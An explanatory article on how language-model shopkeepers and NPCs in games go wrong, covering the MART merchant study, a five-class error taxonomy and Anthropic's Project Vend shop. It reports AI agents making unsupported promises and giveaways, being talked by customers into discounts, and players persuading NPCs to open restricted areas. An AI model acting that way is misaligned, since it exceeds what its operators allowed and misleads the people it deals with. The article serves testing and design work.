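# Unintended behaviour of language-model agents in open-world games: how it arises, how to classify it and how to test for it

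## How a language model plays a character in an open-world game

A non-player character (NPC) is a video game character that no human controls. *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) lists pets, allies, enemies, merchants, quest givers and bystanders among the roles NPCs play, and notes that winning is never an NPC's goal. NPCs exist to make the world richer and more believable for the player. For decades, writers scripted every line an NPC could say. Some developers now connect NPCs to large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and generate new text in response to input. The player can speak or type anything, and the model generates a reply that nobody wrote in advance.

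Nobody checks the model's dialogue in advance. Even during an ordinary purchase, a shopkeeper run by a language model may offer a gift that the game cannot deliver, describe goods that do not exist or get a sum wrong.

An open-world game gives the player a large map to roam and mostly lets them choose the order of activities, whereas a more linear game takes them through levels in a set order. The player may therefore reach a given shop in the first hour or the fiftieth, with plenty of money or none, and before or after a quest that destroys half the street. The shopkeeper's lines have to fit the situation in each case.

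Many open-world games also have a virtual economy, with a currency, priced goods and rules for exchanging them. The game creates currency when a quest pays a reward, a dead bandit drops coins or an NPC merchant buys a player's spare armour. In *Grand Theft Auto VI*, players can earn cash outside the story missions by racing monster trucks, diving for treasure and playing pool, according to The Star's *The grand ambitions of 'Grand Theft Auto VI'* (2026). The game destroys currency when players buy from NPC merchants or pay for repairs, fares and fines. Goods enter the economy as loot, gathered materials, crafted items and merchants' stock, and they leave when players use them up, wear them out or sell them to an NPC. Trade between two players only moves currency and goods from one to the other, apart from any tax the game takes.

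A merchant NPC adds money to the game when it buys and removes money when it sells, and a small pricing mistake can compound. Suppose a player talks a shopkeeper into selling a sword for 45 coins while the shop still buys swords at 50. The player earns 5 coins each time they buy a sword and sell it back, for as long as the game permits the trade. In a single-player game this affects only one saved game, but in a shared world the extra coins eventually affect everyone's prices.

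### Scripted dialogue

Game characters traditionally speak from a dialogue tree. A writer composes the character's lines and the player's possible replies, and sets the conditions under which each appears. A programmer attaches effects to particular choices, so that picking "I'll take it" removes the player's coins and adds the sword. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Active Merchant Non-player Characters* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which builds and tests a language-model merchant, describes the ordinary merchant as a list of items at fixed prices that the player clicks on. The player cannot haggle with such a merchant, and the merchant cannot make a promise that no writer approved.

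Scripted dialogue can go wrong too. If a writer forgets to retire a line, for example, an innkeeper may keep praising a mayor who died two quests ago. But the error is in one line of a finite file, a tester can reproduce it by repeating the same steps, and one correction removes it permanently. Scripting is laborious, however, and the characters have nothing to say about subjects the writers did not foresee. Some studios still do it on a very large scale. TechRadar reports that Rockstar set up a Los Angeles team of writers, directors and producers solely to work on the NPCs of *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

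### One purchase, step by step

The simplest and most common way to put a language model behind a character is for the game to assemble one block of text, send it to one model and use the reply. Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026) found this design in 24 of the 42 research papers they reviewed for *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*. The purchase below is an invented example.

A player with 80 coins asks a ship's chandler in a harbour town for three flasks of lamp oil, and asks whether there is a discount for buying three.

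Before the model runs, the game engine (the program that runs the game world) assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The prompt opens with a persona, here a gruff trader who has spent forty years on the quay and has no patience for gossip. A stock list follows, showing five flasks of lamp oil at 20 coins each. The engine copies this list from the game record, which holds the data it treats as true, namely stock, prices, balances, quests and rules. The prompt then gives the recent conversation and the shop's rules, which allow 10% off for three or more of one item and require the customer's agreement before any sale. The player's words come last.

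The model generates its reply one fragment of text at a time. The developer has specified a format with named fields, so that the engine can pick out the parts it needs:

```
{
  "speech":   "Three flasks, 54 coins. Shall I pack them?",
  "action":   "offer_sale",
  "item":     "lamp_oil",
  "quantity": 3,
  "total":    54
}
```

The engine then compares the fields with the game record. Lamp oil exists, five flasks are enough for an order of three, and three flasks at 20 each, less 10%, come to 54. An offer doesn't change the record, so the engine only displays the sentence in the speech field, which is all the player sees.

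The player says yes. The game sends the model a second prompt, with the offer and the player's answer in its history, and the model returns the action "complete_sale" with the same item, quantity and total. This time the engine also checks that the player has 54 coins and, if the developer has provided a confirmation button, that the player pressed it. The engine then updates the record to show 26 coins in the purse, two flasks on the shelf and three in the player's bag, and the game displays the chandler's closing line.

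A language model is an agent if its output can change something in the game, as this one's does when it moves coins and oil. A model that supplies only conversation is not an agent, although its words can still mislead a player.

### Where speech and game record come apart

In the illustration everything agreed. Nothing in the design guarantees that it will.

The stock list in the prompt is a copy, so it can be out of date or incomplete. Another player may buy the last flasks while the model is still generating, or the developer may have left the harbour blockade out of the prompt. Mian and colleagues point out that a realistic NPC would need faction standings, active quests and hundreds of other facts about the world, far more than fits in a model's input. When the prompt lacks a relevant fact, the model still produces a fluent sentence, based on whatever the training text made likely.

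There is a wider gap between the speech field and the other fields, because the model generates them all but no mechanism keeps the speech consistent with the rest. Suppose the speech had read "54 coins, and I'll send a spare lantern to your ship tomorrow," with every other field unchanged. The engine doesn't check the speech, so it would accept the sale because the item, quantity and total are all valid. The player would believe the promise, but no lantern would arrive, because the game has no deliveries and the reply format has no field for recording one.

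The check covers only what a programmer thought to include. An engine that does not verify the total will accept 45 coins as readily as 54. If it does not check that the player has agreed to buy, a player who only asks the price will be charged when the model returns "complete_sale" in reply to that first question.

To hide the model's delay, a developer may show the speech before the check has finished. If the engine then rejects the sale, the player has already read that the oil is packed. Everything the character says also goes into the history, so the next prompt includes the spare lantern with nothing to mark it as untrue, and a later reply may well build on it.

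Errors of this kind are inherent misbehaviour, meaning output that conflicts with the game record, the rules or the designer's intent even though the player has made an ordinary request in good faith. The fault arises from the model, the prompt or the engine. In an attack, by contrast, the player writes input meant to make the model break its instructions, for example by imitating a command from the developer. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction in their merchant experiment, which excludes deliberate attacks.

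The designer's intent is the hardest of the three standards in that definition to apply, because much of it is never written down. A chandler that gives the full 10% discount to everyone who orders three flasks is following its rules. If the designer meant the discount as a reward for hard bargaining, the behaviour is still wrong, but comparing it with the game record will not reveal the error. Improvised details are also hard to judge, since improvisation is the reason for using a language model. A chandler who mentions a cousin in the next village adds colour and contradicts nothing, but the detail becomes a problem if a player goes to find the cousin and the game has no such character.

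How much a false statement matters depends on the character's job. Gallotta and colleagues distinguish background NPCs, whose dialogue is decorative, from foreground NPCs, who give out information, quests or items and whose dialogue the story heavily constrains. They discuss hallucination, which they define as plausible but false statements, in connection with foreground NPCs. A merchant is a foreground NPC, and its false statements can change what a player pays.

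### What researchers have built

The review by Mian and colleagues gives the widest view of how research systems deal with these gaps. It is a systematic mapping study, which sorts a body of literature into categories and counts the papers in each. The reviewers searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Scopus for work dated from January 2022 to February 2026. Two of them independently screened the titles and abstracts of 377 records, which left 50 papers. They scored these against five quality criteria, dropped the eight that scored below 3 out of 5, and extracted 36 items of information from each of the remaining 42.

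Their counts for the parts most relevant to a shopkeeper are these:

| Component | What it does | Papers, of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| World-state grounding | Puts a summary of the current game state into the prompt | 29 (69%) |
| Rules or output constraints | Limit what the model may produce | 29 (69%) |
| Short-term memory | Keeps the recent conversation in the prompt | 25 (60%) |
| Long-term memory | Stores or summarises earlier events for later use | 13 (31%) |
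| Function calling | Lets the model send the engine a structured request to look something up or do something | 7 (17%) |
| Retrieval | Searches a store of text or skills and adds the matches to the prompt | 6 (14%) |
| Runtime guardrails | Check or block output while the game is running | 2 (5%) |

Developers put most of their effort into the model's input and very little into checking its output. The figure for guardrails probably overstates this contrast somewhat. In 15 of the 42 papers, the model produces both speech and commands for the game engine to execute, and some of those engines presumably refuse impossible commands without anyone calling that a guardrail. Refusing a command still doesn't stop the character from saying something false. The count for function calling also looks low, since the same study classes 20 papers as tool-using agents, but the difference may depend on how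 narrowly the reviewers read each label. The most common safeguard, used in 37 papers, was to put the character's persona and role in the prompt and rely on the model to keep to them.

Hallucination appears as an open problem in 26 of the papers, and 13 treat it as their main safety concern. These counts show that researchers keep running into the problem, but they don't measure how often a given character invents something in an hour of play. To measure that, somebody has to label a particular system's output line by line.

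The choice of model also affects how far such measurements carry over to a real game. Researchers in fourteen papers switched to smaller or lighter models to save time or computing power. The large cloud-hosted models of the period took about 2.6 to 15 seconds to respond, which is a long pause in a conversation. None of the 42 papers directly measured how much the switch reduced quality. However, the makers of *Killer on Board*, a mystery game, acknowledged that their model was too weak to give the characters distinct personalities. It had three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size).

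The corpus is also less about games than its title suggests. Only 20 of the papers concern characters that a human player meets. The other 22 study simulated societies, agents that carry out tasks in *Minecraft*, and similar systems. Mian and colleagues compared the two groups and found the shortage of guardrails in both, so that finding seems reliable. But the exact percentages are a poor guide to what developers of player-facing characters typically build, especially since the search left out the industry's own technical reports.

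### Games that have shipped such characters

Commercial games have nevertheless used AI to voice characters. An early example was *Retail Mage*, which Fortune (2024) described as a multiplayer game about running a magical furniture shop, where the customers' dialogue comes from AI rather than a script. The martial-arts game *Where Winds Meet* has included chatbot NPCs that players address by text or microphone, according to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. It had passed 100 million players by August 2026, as Takahashi (2026) reported in *NetEase's Where Winds Meet tops 100M players worldwide*.

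*Fortnite* may matter more because it makes the technique available to outside developers, who build their own games, or "islands", inside it. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced when those developers could release islands with language-model NPCs to the public, along with ready-made voices and personas for 36 characters. In April, when the feature was still experimental, Epic Games (2026) had explained how it works. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite models take in the player's speech and generate a text reply, ElevenLabs software turns the reply into a voice, and added safety layers keep the responses within Epic's rules for developers. A reply can follow rules about acceptable content and still contradict the game record, which becomes a pressing problem once conversations have consequences in the game. TweakTown's *Fortnite developers can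 now create AI characters* notes that players can persuade these NPCs to trigger events, such as opening a restricted area.

On June 17, 2026, Krafton, the South Korean publisher of the shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, opened a two-week public test of a mode in which the player teams up with an AI partner named Ella. Ella takes spoken requests, searches for supplies and helps to plan. According to the company's announcement, carried by the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞 as *《絕地求生》開啟「PUBG Ally」AI 夥伴測試，迎來 CPC 共同遊玩新時代！* (2026), Ella differs from older NPCs that react to fixed conditions, and uses a small language model that runs on the player's own device.

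Epic and Krafton describe conversation partners and teammates, not merchants who can set prices, and the evidence on haggling shopkeepers still comes mostly from research prototypes. The two companies' choice of models is still useful evidence about what games run on. By late 2026 the strongest language models can prove open theorems, but games that must respond quickly to every player at once tend to use much smaller models. Findings about small models therefore remain relevant to games, although a small model from 2026 is considerably more capable than one of the same size from 2024.

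## The merchant experiment and a classification of errors

Kim and colleagues built their merchant to haggle well, and began to study its errors only when they read the transcripts. Their paper, published in the 2025 proceedings of IJCAI, a large AI conference, analyses the errors after the main results. Although brief, the analysis is a good starting point for a classification, because the paper describes the experiment in enough detail for readers to tell which errors it could reveal and which were unlikely to appear.

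### How the experiment worked

The system, MART (from "More Active meRchanT"), has two parts. An appraiser reads an item's description and estimates its retail price. A negotiator takes the description, the price and the conversation so far, and generates the merchant's next line.

The goods come from *World of Warcraft Classic*, a re-release of Blizzard's online role-playing game. The researchers started with 3,376 items that players can buy and dropped 106 that cost less than 10 coppers (the game's smallest coin), because such prices leave no room for haggling. The remaining 3,270 items cost between 10 and 57,018 coppers, with a median of 1,238. The researchers used 2,616 of them for training, 327 for checking progress during training and the other 327 for the final test.

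Both parts use Meta's publicly downloadable Llama 3 models, in sizes of 1, 8 and 405 billion parameters. For the appraiser, the team compared prompting with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Each prompt listed ten items with their prices and asked for the value of a new one. The team fine-tuned only the two smaller models, using the whole training set and a small add-on that outputs a single number. The largest prompted model came closest to the true prices, but prompted models of every size sometimes failed to give one usable figure.

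Fine-tuning a negotiator in the same way would have required many examples of good haggling, which are hard to obtain. The team therefore generated them by having the largest model play the merchant in 2,943 simulated negotiations, one for each training and validation item. The two smaller "student" models then learned to imitate this "teacher", a technique called knowledge distillation. As an alternative, the team tried zero-shot prompting, which gives a model instructions but no examples, with all three model sizes.

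The instructions included ten sales tactics, because merchants without them strayed from the game's setting. Six of the tactics come from research on persuasion: liking, reciprocity, social proof, consistency, authority and scarcity. The other four appeal to what an item offers a player: enjoyment, stronger abilities, an impressive appearance and value for money. Kim and colleagues later suspected reciprocity, the tendency to return favours, of causing problems.

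OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than a human, played the customer, with instructions to buy the item at 10% to 25% below the retail price. Every conversation began with the customer naming the item it wanted and ended when the customer decided or after 15 turns at most. The researchers left out greetings and small talk to keep the student models focused on bargaining.

### How well the merchants bargained

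The team scored the merchants on persuasiveness, dominance and agreement. For persuasiveness, GPT-4 rated each of the merchant's lines from 1 to 5 on its use of the tactics, and the team averaged 20 ratings per line. The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that ended in a settled price. Dominance measures how much of the disputed money the merchant kept. Kim and colleagues calculate it for each sale and then take the average:

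dominance = (settled price − player's target) ÷ (retail price − player's target)

Suppose an item retails at 1,000 coppers, the player hopes to pay 800, and the merchant and player settle at 900. The merchant has kept 100 of the 200 coppers in dispute, so dominance is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. Dominance would be 1 for a sale at the full 1,000, 0 at 800, and −0.2 at 760, which is less than the player hoped to pay.

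Each model conducted 327 negotiations, one for each test item:

| Merchant model | Persuasiveness | Dominance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, 1 billion parameters | 2.95 | 0.14 | 90.5% |
| Prompted, 8 billion | 3.74 | 0.42 | 96.9% |
| Prompted, 405 billion | 3.92 | 0.47 | 90.8% |
| Distilled, 1 billion | 3.65 | 0.26 | 82.6% |
| Distilled, 8 billion | 3.99 | 0.40 | 81.0% |

The last row has the most useful result for a studio. The distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored slightly higher on persuasiveness than its teacher, which is about fifty times its size, and Kim and colleagues recommend it as the best option. But it closed the fewest sales. The persuasiveness score goes up when a model uses recognisable sales techniques, and these figures give little reason to think that those techniques persuaded the customer.

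Kim and colleagues treat the differences as personalities a developer could choose from. They suggest the prompted 8-billion-parameter model for a friendly merchant, with high agreement and low dominance, and the distilled model for a stubborn merchant, with low agreement and high dominance. The agreement rates fit these descriptions, but the dominance scores don't. The prompted model scored 0.42 and the distilled model 0.40, and the team found no significant difference between them.

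Some of the smallest prompted model's 296 sales must have closed outside the range between the customer's target and the retail price. The model's dominance score has an average of 0.14 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 0.54. If every sale had closed within that range, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.35 with that average. In the sales outside the range, the merchant either accepted less than the customer hoped to pay or charged more than the retail price. Either would be a serious fault in a shop, but the averages don't show how often it happened.

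None of the three scores depends on whether the merchant's statements were true. A merchant that offers a gift the game can't deliver may gain points for persuasiveness, because reciprocity is one of the listed tactics.

### What the researchers found by reading

Three of the authors labelled the merchants' lines by hand and found three kinds of irregularity:

- **Giveaway:** the merchant offers an extra item or an improvement to win the sale, such as a free upgrade to a better pouch.
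- **Improvisation:** the merchant makes up a statement about its stock, such as an offer of a cloak that isn't in the game.
- **Arithmetic error:** the merchant gets a calculation with prices or quantities wrong, such as a 15% discount.

Improvisations came mainly from the prompted model with 1 billion parameters, and arithmetic errors typically came from the four merchants with 1 or 8 billion. The example of a giveaway came from the model with 405 billion. Larger models may therefore invent stock and make arithmetic errors less often without being less prone to unwanted giveaways, but this evidence is weak because the paper gives no counts.

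The study's most serious gap is its lack of counts. The five merchants produced 7,521 lines in the final test, but Kim and colleagues don't report how many of these the three authors read or how many contained each fault. A developer therefore can't tell whether to expect a giveaway in every tenth conversation or every thousandth. Kim and colleagues also report no measure of agreement between the labellers, such as Cohen's kappa, which researchers often use to show how far two people's labels match beyond chance. Such a measure matters most for improvisations, since careful readers can disagree about whether a remark is a false claim or harmless colour.

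It is also unclear whether MART's three kinds of error were all there were, so they are better read as a minimum. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), which tests a customer-facing chat agent, shows how a team can justify the length of such a list. The list began with five known types of failure and grew to ten after the first ten rounds of testing. It then stayed at ten through a manual review of about 200 failures, with nothing new in the last eight rounds. That is some reason to trust the list, though it doesn't prove the list complete.

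Kim and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. They tested only Llama models, and human players might use different tactics from GPT-4o's. The models also date from 2024. Gaps like these are common in the field. Mian and colleagues found that 33 of the 42 papers they reviewed named weak evaluation as an open problem and that 16 did not compare their system with anything else. Researchers have no shared benchmark for such characters, and a typical user study has only 25 to 30 participants.

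The nearest evidence on how often errors occur comes from a detective game. In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, Rahmati and Zhao (2026) had 33 people interrogate a suspect in two 20-minute sessions. In one session, a single Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the suspect, and 17.8% of its replies contained at least one serious error. In the other, the system chose an approved clue before each reply and then checked whether the reply had conveyed it, and the figure was 6.3%. These rates may not carry over to merchants, since the players were trying to extract a confession and many of them bluffed, but they show that an unassisted model of moderate size can make serious errors in about one reply in six.

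### Five classes of error

MART's labels describe what the researchers happened to notice. A tester needs to know what to compare a line with, so the errors are sorted here into five classes according to what the line must be compared with. The examples again use the ship's chandler, who sells lamp oil at 20 coins a flask, with 10% off for three or more.

| Class | What the output conflicts with | Example |
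|---|---|---|
| Unsupported promise | The designer's permissions, or what the game can deliver | "I'll send a spare lantern to your ship tomorrow." |
| Invention | The game record | The chandler offers whale oil, which the shop doesn't stock. |
| Numerical error | Arithmetic | "Three flasks, 45 coins." |
| Procedural error | The required steps | The player asks the price, and the chandler takes 54 coins. |
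| Bad deal or broken agreement | The agent's own limits and commitments | The chandler agrees to hold two flasks until evening, then sells them. |

MART's giveaways count as unsupported promises, its improvisations as inventions and its arithmetic errors as numerical errors. The other two classes had little chance to appear. The merchants exchanged text with a simulated customer and were not connected to a running game, so they had no purse to charge too early. The paper mentions no lowest price that the merchant had to respect. The merchant wrote only four or five lines per negotiation on average, all about a single purchase, so it had little opportunity to break an agreement. The absence of these errors from MART is therefore no evidence that language-model merchants avoid them.

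Suppose the chandler has three lanterns in stock and offers to give one away. The game record confirms that the lantern exists and doesn't forbid the gift. The offer is still an error if the designer never allowed gifts, so permissions need a separate check.

A merchant can get a price wrong in two ways. Suppose the record lists a flask at 20 coins. If a chandler asks 50 coins for two flasks "at 25 each", the multiplication is correct but the unit price is an invention. If the chandler quotes 20 each and still asks 50 for two, the total is a numerical error. The player overpays by ten coins in both cases, but the repair is to supply the right price in the first and a calculator in the second.

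A character can make a procedural error even when its statements are true and its arithmetic is correct. A merchant that charges fifty-four coins for three flasks has the price right, but it makes a mistake if it takes the money before the player has agreed. To detect this, a tester has to check the order of events. For example, the trading prompt in *Aligning Large Language Models with Procedural Rules* (2025) lets a character respond to haggling only after it has made an offer, so a response that is correct after the offer would be an error before it.

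To recognise a bad deal or a broken agreement, a tester must know which deals the merchant was allowed to make and what it has already agreed to. A game may store a minimum price but may not store a remark about keeping two flasks until evening. Mian and colleagues report that language-model characters routinely contradict themselves within a single session, so this class of error is unlikely to be rare.

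Two studies suggest that sorting errors by standard of comparison works in practice. In *State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from MART's, took up the problems that MART had left open. They scored their system separately on three measures across 100 trading dialogues: following the required steps (above 97%), referring to the right items (above 95%) and calculating prices (99.7%). These measures correspond roughly to three of the five classes, and a developer would see from the scores that references to items need the most work.

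Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, applied the same principle to narrators, the models that describe the world and its events in interactive stories. They adapted 100 stories from film synopses and had another model act as a player who tries to derail the plot. A language-model auditor checked every narrator response against a running list of established facts, the plot's fixed rules and the player's latest action. Human experts reviewed 100 of the auditor's verdicts on one narrator and disputed four. This is encouraging, even though reviewing finished verdicts tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

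Ma and colleagues' terms don't match the five classes exactly. They use "commitment" for a rule that the benchmark sets in advance, such as a requirement that a betrayal come after an alliance. In a shop, such a rule would count as a required step. The narrator's own earlier statements go into the list of facts.

### Why one line can carry several labels

The five checks are independent, so a single line can fail more than one. In MART's example of a bad discount, the merchant gets the arithmetic wrong and also offers the 15% discount on a cloak that doesn't exist in the game.

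Ma and colleagues found that this is common, at least for narrators under pressure. Each story ended at the first response with a confirmed conflict. For the model Kimi-K2.5, 66% of the stories had a conflict with the facts, 54% with the plot's rules and 11% with the player's action. These figures add up to 131%, which means that many of the final responses had two or three kinds of conflict.

Error reports should therefore separate the share of lines with at least one error from the rate of each class of error. Adding up the class rates exaggerates the share of faulty lines, while giving each line a single label makes some classes look rarer than they are. Rahmati and Zhao report both the overall share and a breakdown by class. Their safeguards cut the total from 152 errors to 49, but the breakdown shows that cases in which the suspect went along with a player's fabrication rose from about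 two to seven. The numbers are too small to prove that the safeguards caused the increase, but a developer would still want to know about it before relying on the two-thirds drop in the total.

### Why an error in one game is a feature in another

The developer sets four of the five standards, and changing them can make the same output right instead of wrong.

Rahmati and Zhao's suspect is supposed to lie, so a false statement isn't necessarily an error. Their game stores the clues in advance and marks each one as true or false. The model behaves correctly when it gives a stored false alibi, because the game also contains the evidence that exposes it. Making up a false alibi is an error, because the player has no way to disprove it and may waste the session trying. Rahmati and Zhao call invented details with no bearing on the case, such as a childhood memory or a hobby, "benign improvisation"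 and count them as good acting, not errors.

Developers can also change the game to fit the output. Kim and colleagues point out that a studio could add support for giveaways and an approval step for items that a merchant makes up. An approved cloak would then become new stock.

The right amount of invention may differ even between characters in the same game. Figueiredo and Elumeze (2025), in *Symbolically Scaffolded Play*, built a detective game in which GPT-4o plays two suspects and an interviewer who sets the player's task. They compared a tightly structured prompt with a looser one. The tighter prompt made the interviewer more consistent but the suspects less believable. This evidence is thin because the judge was a language model, and the ten human players in an earlier test of tight and loose prompts noticed no reliable difference. Still, the result is plausible, because a player needs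 accurate facts from the interviewer but expects a suspect to be evasive.

Even a wrong total can be intended, since a designer might want a crooked trader who overcharges, with a reward for players who notice. The engine would then have to calculate the correct total as well, to detect when a player had caught the cheat. In all these cases, somebody has to write down what the character is allowed to do before a tester can label anything. Otherwise two testers could read the same line and reasonably disagree.

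### Comparison with a taxonomy of causes

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, by Vinay (2025) of Microsoft Security Research, lists fifteen ways in which software built on language models can fail. The list covers such software in general, not just games, and is divided into three groups of five according to where in the system the failure arises.

| Group | Where the failure arises | Failure modes |
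|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Inside the model, even when the prompt is correct | Hallucination; self-contradiction; plans that stall or loop; overconfidence; ignoring the limits of the task |
| Input and context | Before the model generates anything | Ambiguous prompts; prompt injection; lost context; unfamiliar subject matter; conflicting instructions |
| System and operation | After generation, in the surrounding software | Faulty function calls; breakdowns in outside tools; failed communication between agents; violations of business rules; quality lost to cost-cutting |

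Suppose the chandler quotes 18 coins for a flask that costs 20. In the five-part classification this is an invention, whatever caused it. In Vinay's taxonomy it could be a hallucination, lost context if the stock list had dropped out of the prompt, a breakdown in an outside tool if a price lookup had failed, or cost-cutting if the studio had switched to a weaker model to save money. A tester with a transcript and the price list can establish that 18 is wrong but usually can't identify the cause, which the programmer needs to know to fix the fault.

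The five classes are therefore better suited to detecting errors, and Vinay's modes to diagnosing them. Replacing either list with the other would lose information. For example, Vinay's category for violations of business rules would cover both a forbidden gift and a sale without the player's consent, although these need quite different tests. Vinay's list has no separate category for arithmetic errors, but it includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text the model receives. The five classes leave this out because it is an attack, not inherent misbehaviour.

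Vinay's grouping also mixes causes and effects. One of its modes, violation of business rules, is an effect that any of several other modes could produce. The list draws on existing research and includes no new counts of these failures, so a developer can't tell from it which of the fifteen to look for first.

The five classes also miss some failures, because they apply only to what a character says or does. A chandler that replies to every "yes" with "Shall I pack them?" never misstates a price, breaks a promise or takes money too early, but the player never gets the oil. Vinay's list includes this failure under plans that stall or loop.

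## Promises the game cannot keep

In one of MART's test negotiations, a customer wanted a Cadet Belt but not at the merchant's price, so the merchant offered a "free upgrade to a premium pouch" to close the sale. Kim and colleagues give this as their example of a giveaway, or unsupported promise. The conversation was not connected to a game, so nobody had to deliver the pouch. In a real game, the result would depend on what the developer had connected to the model.

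Suppose the engine cannot record a gift. It transfers the coins and the belt, but not the promised pouch. Every entry in the game record is correct, yet the player has been cheated, because the pouch was part of the reason they accepted the price. If the player complains, the model may well find the promise in the conversation history and confirm that the pouch is on its way.

If the developer has given the model a general function for putting items in a player's bag, the player gets the pouch, and an item that no designer planned for enters the economy. One pouch does little harm, but gifts add up in a shared world with many customers. In a hypothetical game, players make 100,000 purchases a day and merchants add a free item to 1% of them. If each item is worth 1,238 coppers, the median price in MART's data, the day's 1,000 gifts are worth 1,238,000 coppers, or 123.8 gold at 10,000 coppers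 to the gold coin. Players who receive these items don't need to buy them, so coins that the shops would have removed stay in circulation.

Both the number of sales and the 1% are made up, but the calculation shows that the value of the gifts matters as much as their number. The most expensive item in the data costs 57,018 coppers, and giving it away 22 times would cost more than all 1,000 median gifts. A cap on the number of gifts therefore protects the economy only if their value is capped too.

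MART's dominance score leaves out this cost because its formula contains only the price in coins. For example, if an item retails at 1,000 coppers, the player hopes to pay 800 and they settle at 950, dominance is 0.75, which looks like hard bargaining. But if the merchant also gave away a pouch worth 200 coppers, it effectively received only 750, and a score that counted the pouch would be −0.25. A studio that chose its merchant by dominance could pick one that keeps its prices high by giving away stock.

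In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle customer complaints. They scored the quality of the handling and separately recorded goodwill, the discretionary amount the agent finally offered. Qwen3-32B offered about 40% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but handled the complaints less well. A merchant test could likewise report the value of extras separately from the agreed price.

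### Is the prompt or the model at fault?

Kim and colleagues suspect that the cause is reciprocity, one of the ten sales tactics in their prompt. A merchant using this tactic does the customer a favour first and counts on getting one back, and in a shop the obvious favour is a free item. If the researchers are right, the model was following the prompt, and a developer can fix much of the problem by deleting one line from it.

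The team's early trial of a prompt without tactics can't settle the question, because the paper gives no count of giveaways for it. An ablation could, by removing one component of a system and measuring what changes. The same model would sell the same items to the same simulated customer under four prompts:

- all ten tactics;
- the nine tactics other than reciprocity;
- all ten tactics, plus a rule against offering extras;
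- no tactics.

People who didn't know which prompt had produced each transcript would then count the giveaways. If giveaways almost disappeared with the nine-tactic prompt, reciprocity would be the main cause. If they continued at the same rate with no tactics in the prompt, the cause would have to be the model or the customer. The labellers should therefore also note whether the customer had asked for something extra. Kim and colleagues gave their simulated customer a prompt about tactics too, and a customer who tries to get a gift tests the model differently from one who only haggles over the price.

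Such a study would need far more conversations than MART's 327 per model. Telling a giveaway rate of 1% from one of 0.5% by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 4,700 negotiations under each prompt. The distilled merchants would need separate treatment, because training on the large model's transcripts may have taught them to give things away, and changing their prompt might not undo that.

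The rival explanation is that companies train language models to be helpful assistants, which makes them lenient when they play shopkeepers. The complaint study partly supports both explanations. Under the same simulation procedure, Llama 3.3 70B offered less than a quarter as much goodwill as Qwen3-32B on average, so the choice of model matters. But when Ng and colleagues added guidance on complaint-handling procedure to Llama's prompt, its average offer rose from 10.66 to 19.80, so the prompt matters too. They also found that agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and did much better when they had the customer's full story from the start. Some of the generosity may be a quick way to end a difficult conversation.

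Unlike a complaint desk, however, a merchant usually isn't supposed to compensate people. The best evidence about a shopkeeper told to make money comes from a real shop.

### Claude's shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves. The published part of Claudius's instructions included the goal of making a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but no list of sales tactics.

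Claudius lost money. Customers talked it into numerous discount codes, and others then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. An employee questioned why it offered a 25% staff discount when almost every customer was on the staff. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but went back to offering them within days. It once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

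Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. This is plausible, since nobody appears to have told Claudius to do favours. However, the customers were Anthropic employees, who started trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Their success shows that Claudius was easy to persuade, but it is weak evidence of how often Claudius would have given things away to customers who only wanted to buy something.

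For the second phase, Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and rebuilt much of the system around the model. According to Anthropic's report on that phase, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius received customer-tracking software, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive to set targets and rule on financial decisions.

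After Cash arrived as chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. These figures make Cash look more effective than it was. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled over the same period, and Anthropic points out that both gave up the revenue entirely, whereas a discount may give up only part of it. Anthropic concluded that Cash had not helped much and might even have been a hindrance. Cash had the same weaknesses as Claudius because it ran on the same model. A studio that uses a second copy of its merchant model to approve gifts should expect a similar result.

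The more useful changes were mundane. Anthropic prompted Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* dates the start of steady weekly profits to October 2025. But the model, tools, instructions and supervision had all changed, and staff had grown tired of pressing for deals, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The shop also remained easy to exploit. Anthropic's own testers still found ways to fool it, and the company invited reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* to try as well.

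### Characters that talk but do not act

A character can also promise something that the designer allows and the game supports, but then fail to make the function call that would carry it out. This lets the player down in the same way but needs a different fix.

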